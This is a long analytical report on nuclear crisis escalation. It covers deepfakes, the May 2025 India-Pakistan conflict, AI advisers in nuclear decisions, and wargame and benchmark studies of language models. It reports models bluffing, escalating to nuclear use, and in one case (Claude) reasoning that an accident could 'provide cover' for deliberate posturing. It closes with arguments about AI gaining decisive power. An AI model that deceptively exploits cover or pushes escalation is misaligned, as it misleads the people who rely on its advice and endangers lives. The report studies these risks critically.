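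Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, warns that America's nuclear warning systems are not ready for AI. A fake video can change how leaders interpret what a radar detects, even though it cannot change the radar data. A convincing video of a rival leader announcing war could raise a leader's prior estimate of an attack from 0.1% to 1%. In the earlier example, that increase raises the leader's estimate that a single alarm is real from 49% to 91%.

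Fakes can also reach officials privately, where no journalist or open-source analyst will see them. The Lowy Institute describes how someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. It also discusses the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025, when AI-generated falsehoods circulated alongside many falsehoods of older kinds.

In late 2025, the company Reality Defender placed fake material in a NATO exercise for experienced war planners, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*. The planners repeatedly ignored accurate reports in favour of one fabricated news video, and they ordered military action against a fictional region because of it. Reality Defender sells software for detecting such fakes, and its published account gives neither the number of planners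 nor a comparison with a group that saw no fake. The exercise shows that experienced officers can be fooled, but not how often this would happen.

### Signalling restraint in public

Fast public messages can also calm a crisis. Hours after Iran's missile attack of January 2020, its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, wrote on Twitter that Iran had "concluded" its response and did not want war. Washington and the rest of the world could read this at once. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy points to public appeals from European governments during the same crisis, including a German offer to promote de-escalation. Williams and Drew describe a case where a fast public message might have helped. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Putin could not reach President Bush to find out why American forces had gone on higher alert.

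In the India-Pakistan crisis of February 2019, both leaders seem to have used social media cautiously. Prime Minister Modi's last post about the attack on Indian troops came a week before India's air strike and did not name Pakistan, while Prime Minister Imran Khan's posts called for dialogue. After Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, users in both countries spread hashtags against war and for his release, according to The National Interest's *Dangerous Political Agendas in India and Pakistan are Being Promoted Via Twitter* (2020). Khan released the pilot within days, and tension fell. The hashtags may have made that decision easier, though Khan had good diplomatic reasons for it anyway.

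Public information can expose a bluff or a lie without changing the outcome. In early 2022, commercial satellite images and published American intelligence showed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine. Russia denied that it planned to invade. Few Western governments believed its pretexts, but it invaded anyway.

Freedman and Williams studied state information campaigns in four cases: the 2019 India-Pakistan crisis, the 2020 confrontation with Iran, China's messaging about COVID-19, and the Russia-Ukraine conflict from 2013 to 2023. They found little evidence that such campaigns influence crises as much as military and economic power do. Governments struggled to control the effects and usually had more success with their own citizens than with foreigners. But a campaign that works only at home can still make it harder for a leader to back down.

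Their finding also does not rule out harm from a single message. They describe how Trump planned, during the confrontation with North Korea in 2017 and 2018, to announce on Twitter that the families of American troops were leaving South Korea. North Korea would probably have taken this as a sign of imminent attack, but advisers talked him out of it. Freedman and Williams see the main danger in a leader who makes inflammatory statements without taking advice. Williams and Drew recommend that American officials not tweet during a crisis, but that rule would not have prevented Trump's threat of "fire and fury" against North Korea, which he made aloud to journalists.

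### How much has anyone measured?

Very few experiments test whether faster or less reliable public news changes what leaders do. Most surveys measure citizens' opinions or the credibility of threats, and surveys can mislead. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey experiment with SIGNAL, an experimental wargame in which players could respond to one another. In the survey, having nuclear weapons tailored for limited use made escalation more likely, but the effect was smaller in the game. An effect of tweets on support for retaliation might also shrink if people had to deal with an opponent's response.

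Wargames come closer to the conditions of a real decision. In the Hoover Institution's International Crisis Wargame Series, designed to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability, teams of four to six people act as a national security cabinet and plan responses to two imaginary crises. A similar design could test the effect of speed by giving some teams a day before the news became public and others ten minutes, with everything else the same. No published wargame appears to have done this.

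## What did the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025 show?

From 7 to 10 May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery while invented news about the fighting reached millions of people. Fewer than 200 people died, and neither country used nuclear weapons. The conflict is the best recent test of whether false information can push nuclear-armed states into a larger war.

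The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, finds that both governments tried to limit their attacks and gave fewer open nuclear signals than in many of their earlier crises. They still surprised each other several times.

### From Pahalgam to the last night

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack and suggested that India had staged it as a pretext. India had used force after similar attacks in 2016 and 2019, so the authorities in Pakistani Kashmir expected a strike and closed religious schools that India might bomb.

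| Date | What happened | New threshold | How it surprised or alarmed the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 April | India suspends the 1960 treaty that divides the Indus rivers | First suspension of a treaty that had survived every earlier crisis | Pakistan says it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war |
| 7 May | India hits nine sites that it calls terrorist camps; Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft | First Indian cruise missiles fired at Pakistan; deepest strikes into Pakistani Punjab since 1971 | Two targets were in cities that many had thought too sensitive to attack; India probably did not expect its losses |
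| Nights of 7–9 May | Pakistan apparently sends waves of drones; India attacks air-defence radars | First drone war between the two countries | Pakistan denies sending drones, so India's reply looks to Pakistanis like new aggression |
| Night of 9–10 May | India strikes at least 11 military sites, most of them air bases; Pakistan fires short-range missiles | Pakistan's first use of conventional ballistic missiles against India | Each side could believe that the other had raised the stakes |

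Both governments observed limits. On the first night India avoided Pakistani military targets, which left the air defences intact and may have caused India to lose aircraft. There is no evidence that crewed aircraft from either side crossed the border, and ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, where shelling killed more than 50 people.

The conflict included inadvertent escalation on a small scale, as some moves that one government considered restrained alarmed the other. On 8 May India described its attack on Pakistani radars as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". By India's account, Pakistan had sent drones to fairly small cities, but India's reply hit targets in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities. Clary thinks that even Pakistanis who believed India's account may not have seen this as an equal response.

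The order of events on the last night is still uncertain. In McClafferty's chronology, India's missile strikes began at 1.40 a.m. Indian time. But Indian officials said at a briefing that morning that Pakistani missiles attacked Indian bases after 1.40 a.m. At about 2.10 a.m., Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles and that all of them had landed in India. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of the real, imminent Indian attack. If the second explanation is right, Pakistan's military acted on a faulty warning in the middle of a battle.

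### The air bases and the nuclear command

At 2 or 2.30 a.m. Pakistani time (accounts differ), India hit Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, and the noise woke people in the capital. The Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for nuclear planning, has its offices in the same military compound, just over a kilometre from the base.

McClafferty considers this strike the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the conflict. Former Indian officers told her that it was not an attack on nuclear facilities, although one said the location was meant to show that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistan's leaders could have read that as a threat to kill them before they could order retaliation. Clary judges that India may have been knocking on doors but "remained several doors away from the nuclear one". It is unknown whether Pakistan understood it that way.

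India's earlier attacks on radars added to the danger because each one, though a limited reply to a drone raid, left Pakistan a little less able to stop the next air attack. Posen had warned that ordinary air operations could gradually expose a nuclear-armed opponent in this way. Pakistan's restraint towards a nuclear-armed attacker is stronger evidence against quick nuclear escalation than Russia's restraint after Ukraine's raids. But the strikes on the air bases lasted one night and disabled none of the bases for long, so the conflict tested only the opening stage of Posen's scenario.

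A 1988 agreement forbids India and Pakistan from attacking each other's declared nuclear facilities, and both kept to it. The agreement does not cover air bases, and some of the bases India hit had nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles on site or nearby.

At 7.30 that morning Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons. Three hours later Khawaja Asif, the defence minister who had answered a fake story with a nuclear threat in 2016, said no meeting had been scheduled. There is no public confirmation that the authority met. Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders probably wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire. The announcement could have worked as a nuclear signal even if they never intended to hold the meeting.

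American officials had become alarmed before this. On 8 May Vice-President J.D. Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn that dramatic escalation was highly probable. According to CNN, new intelligence had changed his mind. The New York Times linked the American alarm to the Nur Khan strike, but by CNN's account Vance phoned several hours before India hit the base. Clary suggests that Washington may have seen Pakistan preparing missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the intelligence concerned an Indian missile launch. People outside government don't know what American officials saw, so they can't say with confidence how close Pakistan came to preparing nuclear weapons.

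### Measuring the false reports

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts from several platforms for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a Washington think tank. They searched for keywords that fact-checkers had already linked to false stories. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts, and only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate. Because the researchers searched for known falsehoods, these figures do not measure how much of what people read was false.

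For *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) checked claims on X from 6 to 11 May against news reports and official statements, then used monitoring software to find the most popular versions of the false ones. One post, which said that the whole port of Karachi was in ashes, had 2 million views. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port. On 9 May the port's own account announced heavy damage, but the port blamed the post on a hacker.

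In August 2026, Khan, Khan and colleagues published *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study for the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation. It describes about 1,100 harmful posts from six platforms, most of them from Indian accounts. CSOH supplied the Indian data, so the study is not an independent check on CSOH's findings. The Indian majority may partly reflect how the two organisations gathered their material. The total includes hate speech as well as disinformation, and the researchers did not try to measure how common disinformation was or how it affected opinion.

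Television made the rumours more believable. On 9 May Times Now Navbharat, a Hindi news channel, told viewers that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. Other Indian channels reported that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, was under arrest after a coup, or that India had captured Islamabad. Pakistani outlets also broadcast invented victories. The Pakistani government's X account posted a video, viewed 2.4 million times, that included a clip from a computer game.

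In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman admitted losing two fighter jets. In others, Pakistan's prime minister conceded defeat and Indian leaders apologised to Pakistan. Old footage was more common than AI-generated material, and people on both sides passed off clips of other wars and accidents as new. Some did so deliberately. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account with more than 460,000 followers, urged, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it".

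The most worrying rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base, and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied it, and Clary found almost no evidence for it. Around midnight on 12 May, several Indian accounts posted nearly identical claims of a medical emergency in Pakistan, using hospital photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic and a forged government letter. By then the ceasefire was two days old, so these posts could not have affected the fighting.

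### What platforms and fact-checkers did

Fact-checkers could not keep up with the false posts. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, had examined about 70 of them by the end of 7 May. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking website, published its conclusions before finishing the full articles, and ran suspected deepfakes through software that detects synthetic voices. Corrections did spread to WhatsApp and YouTube. Many people asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether a story was true, but Rizvi found that its answers were often invented or out of date.

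Community Notes were inconsistent. A video of a plane crash in Philadelphia, relabelled as an attack on Karachi, received a note within 40 minutes. The Pakistani government's video had none for more than 20 hours, and the original post about Karachi port still had none weeks later.

India concentrated on restricting access to information. It ordered X to block users in India from seeing about 8,000 accounts, many of which belonged to Pakistanis and Kashmiris. This made it harder for Indians to see what Pakistanis were saying, but did nothing to stop fabricated reports on Indian television. India also blocked The Wire, an Indian news site, for about a day, until the site removed an article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down an Indian jet. Pakistan lifted its long-standing ban on X, reportedly so that its citizens could answer Indian claims.

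By August 2026, TikTok had removed most of the posts that the Digital Rights Foundation had recorded there, and Meta had removed many from Facebook and Instagram. All the recorded posts on X were still up. The conflict lasted four days, so removing posts several months later could do little to limit their effect on it.

ISD recommends that platforms plan ahead for such crises, so that they can review viral claims before television picks them up, stop paying accounts that repeatedly spread falsehoods, and bring in extra staff who know the region's languages. ISD also recommends closer coordination with the authorities, but that would be difficult in a conflict like this one because both governments were withholding information and one had posted false footage. The Digital Rights Foundation points out that India and Pakistan have no shared means of rebutting a viral claim. Either side could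 send a denial over the hotline between their military headquarters, but it would help only if the other side believed it.

### Did a falsehood change any decision?

Khan and colleagues at CSOH write that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation". The Digital Rights Foundation goes further and says disinformation brought the two states "to the edge of miscalculation". Neither source identifies a decision that a leader made because of a false report.

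The main decisions have simpler explanations. India spent two weeks preparing its first strike, and its later attacks followed what it said were Pakistani drone raids. Pakistan fired its missiles after India had repeatedly struck its territory. Both governments stopped fighting while the false reports were at least as wild as before. This fits Clary's finding that they chose their steps carefully, even when they misjudged how the other would react. In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Neog describes how hard it was for analysts in India to know what was real, and how rumours of shortages led to talk of hoarding in the border city of Jammu. But she sees no evidence that governments lost control of information.

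The closest thing to an example is a warning about Karachi. According to one Indian journalist, Pakistani officers contacted the Indian military on the morning of 10 May because they feared an imminent attack on the port. Indian television channels had been reporting such an attack for more than a day. However, Indian warships were at sea within reach of Pakistan, so the officers had good reason to worry even without those reports. The conversation does not appear in India's official timeline, and Clary is unsure of the details.

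Pakistan's denial of its drone raids is more likely than any deepfake to have increased the danger. If Pakistan did launch the raids, as the evidence suggests, its government kept its people from knowing why India replied on 8 May. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained that day that the army should have hit back the night before, when it apparently had. The denial therefore created public pressure for a retaliation that had already taken place.

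Whether leaders can check a story for themselves also matters. Pakistan's generals knew there had been no coup and could find out whether anyone had bombed the Kirana Hills. Officials in Delhi could not as easily find out what was happening inside Pakistan's army headquarters. A report that Munir was under arrest might have led them to wonder who controlled Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and to prepare for the worst. Nothing suggests they did so in 2025, but both governments' internal records remain closed, and leaders have little reason to admit that a fake video frightened them.

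### How the fighting stopped

On the morning of 10 May (late on 9 May in Washington) Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to Munir and offered American help in starting talks with India. This appealed to Pakistan because India has long refused to let outsiders mediate over Kashmir. Pakistan's head of military operations then called his Indian counterpart on the military hotline at 9.15 a.m. Indian time, but nobody answered, officially because the Indian general was in meetings. The two men spoke at 1.15 p.m. and agreed at 3.30 p.m. to stop firing from 5 p.m.

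President Trump announced the ceasefire at 5.25 p.m. and credited American mediation. India's announcement, half an hour later, did not mention the United States. Pakistan thanked Washington, but India called the ceasefire an agreement between the two militaries that Pakistan had requested, and denied Rubio's statement that the two countries would hold broad talks at a neutral site.

The military hotline was useful because both sides trusted it enough to arrange the details of the ceasefire. In some earlier crises they had not used it, because each feared the other would use it to deceive. But the officers on the line could not stop the fighting until their political leaders had decided to. McClafferty also warns against relying on the American government, which was at first reluctant to get involved.

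Uncertainty about the results made it easier for both sides to claim success. Munir agreed to pursue a ceasefire before his staff could have known how much damage their missiles had done. Satellite pictures later showed almost no damage, but Pakistan could still claim that it had hit Indian bases hard and destroyed Indian jets. India said nothing about its lost aircraft until June, so the government faced less pressure to avenge them, much as Trump faced less pressure to retaliate after Iran's missile attack in January 2020.

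Clear evidence also helped India's government. In 2019 satellite pictures had cast doubt on its claims about an air strike, but in 2025 it quickly published images of the damage it had done. Jency Jacob of BOOM thinks early official pictures satisfied Indian audiences for a while and reduced the demand for invented victories. McClafferty's interviewees thought the competing stories of success had let both governments stop without appearing to back down, but she finds no evidence that they were decisive.

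### Why confidence may be dangerous next time

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military officers from India and Pakistan. She concludes that both sides believed they could control the escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, though Indians and Pakistanis disagreed about how weak that reason was. The interviews show what informed people thought afterwards, which may differ from what the leaders thought at the time.

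She places the conflict in Bell and Macdonald's stability-instability model, where nuclear war is unlikely and smaller fights are more tempting. But she sees signs of a shift towards brinkmanship, because faster attacks and misreading on both sides are making these crises harder to control.

India and Pakistan have drawn opposite lessons from the conflict. Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026), in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, report that India now believes it can fight a conventional war without provoking a nuclear response, while Pakistan believes its own response proved that deterrence left India no room for such a war. If India acts on its lesson by striking harder, Pakistan will have to respond more forcefully to show that India has no such room. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, describes a growing set of official and semi-official accounts on each side. As these accounts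 become settled national histories, either government may find it harder to admit that it was partly lucky.

Two days after the ceasefire, Modi also publicly promised a military response to any future terrorist attack and said India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Backing down would hurt him politically at home, and a militant group that wanted a war could use the promise to provoke one. One interviewee told McClafferty that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from where the last one ended. A government that wanted to show more resolve than in 2025 would have to go beyond strikes on air bases.

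India's preference for fighting without a ground invasion makes another round more likely. Lalwani and colleagues describe a new enthusiasm for "non-contact warfare", which uses missiles, drones and cyber operations instead. It costs less than a full war, but they doubt that it hurts Pakistan enough to change its behaviour, so India may have to repeat it. The total risk of nuclear use would then grow with each exchange, even if both governments were just as careful every time.

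Lalwani and colleagues also find that some former Indian officers see value in showing that Pakistan cannot protect its nuclear arsenal. Such a threat would remove one of the main reasons the 2025 conflict stayed limited. Pakistan could hold back after a strike near its nuclear headquarters as long as it believed its weapons were safe. If it came to doubt this, its leaders could conclude from the same strike that they had to use their weapons before losing them.

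## What changes when AI systems advise on nuclear decisions?

An AI system could launch nuclear weapons without further human approval once someone had switched it on. Other systems could recommend a course of action to the people who decide, or only shape what those people's advisers see, for example by summarising intelligence or choosing which reports an analyst reads first. Governments have mostly made promises about launching. The other uses are closer to current practice, and the US military relied on AI to support decisions in its war against Iran, according to Samotin (2026).

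### What the promises cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea, whose 2022 law provides for automatic strikes in some circumstances. The statements vary so much that experts count them differently. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), for example, write in *Delegating Destruction* that Russia has made no pledge like those of the United States, China, Britain and France.

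Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 to keep AI out of launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending that agreement to all nuclear-armed states. American law also calls for a human in the loop. A practical reason for restraint is that an enemy could try to fool an AI system used in these decisions by manipulating the data it receives, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

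Little of this covers advice. A president who orders a strike on an AI system's recommendation, or acts on a false report that an AI system wrote, has still made the decision. On Blair's timetable, the president has about seven minutes to deliberate, which leaves little time to find out where a recommendation came from. According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and communications.

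### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Some governments might see an advantage in letting a computer launch nuclear weapons. Schelling pointed out that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation makes the threat more believable by removing the person who would hesitate. They compare it to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. The Soviet "dead hand" system was meant for retaliation, but an aggressor could use the same idea to deter others from helping its victim.

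In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible and makes people more willing to back down. They surveyed members of the British Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Moscow threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. In some versions, Russia had automated the threat. All three studies gave at least some evidence that automation had one or both of these effects, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". They do not recommend such systems, but they warn that states may be tempted to build them.

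The experiment probably makes automated threats look easier to use than they would be. Its participants could accept the automated system as part of the scenario, whereas a real Russian government would have to convince NATO that the system existed and that nobody in Moscow could quietly switch it off. If NATO thought somebody could, the threat would be no more credible than an ordinary one. Even if NATO were convinced, a fault in the system could start the war the threat was meant to avoid. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though the market recovered and a nuclear explosion could not be reversed.

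### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published that September. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) explains that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report, and that the military was preparing to intercept the ship by force. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

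Biddle's title overstates the evidence. Intercepting a ship need not lead to war, the account rests on unnamed sources, and people did catch the mistake. But if they had missed it, Washington would have used force against a Chinese ship for a reason that Beijing knew to be false. Chinese leaders might then have looked for another explanation, such as the start of a blockade, and inadvertent escalation often begins with this kind of misunderstanding.

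The incident also shows that a promise of human control would have helped little, because a person asked the model for the report, other people read it, and officers planned the operation. An intelligence report can be more dangerous than a false social media post because its readers assume that a trained analyst has already checked it.

### Suspicion, overload and numbers too large to feel

Johnson argues that AI could strengthen all three causes of inadvertent escalation that Posen identified. AI could worsen the security dilemma if it helps conventional forces find mobile missiles and submarines, or if the owners of those weapons believe it does. Johnson notes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures for its budget and development.

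AI also makes armed forces more dependent on data. If an army fights well with its networks and badly without them, its enemy has a reason to attack the networks early, and the army has a reason to act before that happens. Officials may also understand a conflict less well even as they receive more information, because they fall back on mental shortcuts when they have more reports than they can read.

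Posen's remaining cause of inadvertent escalation was the military preference for attack. Johnson expects armed forces to fit AI into their existing plans and habits, including offensive ones. Rivals also have no shared understanding of how serious an attack with the new weapons would be. One government might consider a cyber attack on a command network a modest step, while the other might see it as preparation for a nuclear strike.

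Johnson's argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested how online deception would affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. Some of his mechanisms could also work in reverse. Sensors that help Blue find Red's missiles could show that Red is not preparing to fire them, and so lower Blue's estimate of the chance of attack.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, are more concerned with how people process the information they receive. In their example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but doesn't provide the context needed to judge why, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. During a crisis, AI could deliver many such facts faster than anyone can think about them.

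Psychic numbing is the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. The share who preferred the strike to continuing the ground war was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and only four percentage points lower, 27.6%, when it would kill 2 million.

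The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the survey did not involve AI. It is good evidence that accurate casualty figures do not guarantee a careful decision, but not that AI makes the problem worse. Slovic and Lin claim that it does, based on the plausible assumption that people under more pressure will rely more on their first reactions.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

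Other researchers have studied the advice itself by giving language models decisions to make. The early studies used models that are long out of date. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations and found that most models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

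*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) studied longer crises. It ran a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time.

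Payne also added accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident. The rival saw only the action, much as Washington in 1962 saw only that a Soviet missile had destroyed a U-2. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. A 6% chance of an accident on each move would produce that figure in a game of average length, which had about 31 moves between the two sides. Some models tried to exploit their accidents. In its reasoning, Claude suggested that an accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

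| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against military forces in the area of fighting, while strategic ones are meant for strikes on the enemy's homeland. At least one side used tactical weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that involved tactical nuclear use or something more severe. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

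GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In one deadline game, after 18 turns that Payne describes as a pattern of restraint, it chose a large campaign of tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited" to military targets. The accident rule turned this into all-out strategic war. GPT-5.2's other strategic war began as a final nuclear warning, which the same rule escalated. In both cases, deliberate steps had brought the crisis to a point where one accident could start a strategic war. Gemini was the only model that chose strategic war.

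### What the tournament can and cannot tell

The rules of the game probably account for some of this aggression. Payne's states were invented, and every game had a winner, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. In 1962, by contrast, Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles, get something in return and keep his country safe. In some scenarios, Payne also told the player that an opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. A model that played this leader recklessly may have been following its instructions.

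The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 played so few open-ended games that its 17% represents a single case. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The percentages are a poor guide to what any model would recommend to a real president. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is still a useful warning, because real crises often have deadlines. If officials tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines, they might conclude that it was cautious, then discover in an emergency that it wasn't.

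### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, ran a much larger but simpler test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences about the danger it faced. Eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times, for 380,560 responses in total.

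In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8% of ERNIE's answers to 23% of GLM's. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never made one.

The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24%, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. For DeepSeek, that figure was 42%. An officer who asked once and received a nuclear recommendation would not know whether the model would repeat it. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but Jensen and colleagues warn that stable answers are not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent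 model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' recommendations also varied by country. On average, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea had to decide and about 10% when the United States did. This difference is not necessarily bias, since some countries do plan to use nuclear weapons early. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. When added sentences said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, nuclear recommendations rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM.

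GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but it used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games. A long game offers more opportunities for nuclear use, but this explains only part of the difference. If each of 31 moves had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it, but Payne observed it in 95%. The rest of the difference probably comes from facing a rival that strikes back and from having a game to win. A low rate of nuclear recommendations on single questions therefore does not show that a model would stay cautious through a long crisis.

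The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a government's own advisers would be steadier. Its models could not consult an ally, send a private message or ask for more information. All the questions were in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Two of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were newer than the versions Payne used, but neither study covers models released later in 2026. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system before anyone relies on it.

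### Could AI improve judgement?

There is a reasonable case that AI could reduce nuclear risk. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the optimists' arguments, which include better early warning and using AI to find weaknesses in a state's own nuclear command system. Payne thinks language models could play thousands of simulated crises to test policies that governments cannot safely try out, provided researchers first learn where the models' choices differ from people's.

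AI might also help prevent the misunderstandings that lead to inadvertent escalation. In the imaginary dispute over the islands, an AI system that routinely compared exercise plans with the locations of foreign nuclear forces could have warned Blue's navy about Red's submarine base months earlier, when there was time to check the warning and move the exercise.

Payne's games offer mixed evidence about harder cases. In one game, Claude's reasoning identified the possibility that both sides were mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. In another, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then escalated sharply, on the grounds that backing down would encourage its rivals. A system can therefore explain Jervis's spiral model correctly and still recommend a step that makes the spiral worse.

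How a system presents options may matter as much as its accuracy. When participants in the survey that Slovic and Lin describe saw both nuclear strikes side by side, they noticed the difference in deaths, and support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%. But the comparison also made the smaller strike look moderate, and support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%. A human or AI adviser could therefore make nuclear use more likely, without saying anything false, by listing a very destructive option beside a less destructive one.

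The risk from AI advice depends heavily on whether people still check it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, can cancel the benefit of a better system. Suppose an AI adviser wrongly recommends a strike in 2% of crises and officers catch nine out of ten of these errors, so they miss an error in 0.2% of crises. If engineers halve the error rate to 1%, but officers come to trust the system and catch only half of its errors, they miss an error in 0.5% of crises.

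Nobody knows how often officers would accept wrong AI advice in a real crisis. Samotin, who surveyed 236 West Point cadets for a study of automation bias, describes the evidence on how armed forces use AI advice as limited. Officers will form most of their trust in AI advice during peacetime, and Chatham House points out that peacetime data may differ from crisis data. One precaution would be to include wrong AI advice in exercises, without warning the officers, and measure how often they reject it.

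## Could advanced AI give one actor decisive power?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology or other power large enough to allow "complete world domination". Nuclear weapons have never given anyone that much power. The United States was the only country with them from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Some researchers think AI could give an actor more power than nuclear weapons have, because it might improve itself, do almost any kind of work and disable an opponent's nuclear forces.

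### The argument

Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. He argued that a machine able to improve its own design might reach that level before any other project could catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct a newer version before criticising it. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. The reasoning comes down to four claims:

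1. AI can speed up its own improvement.
2. A modest lead can therefore become a large one.
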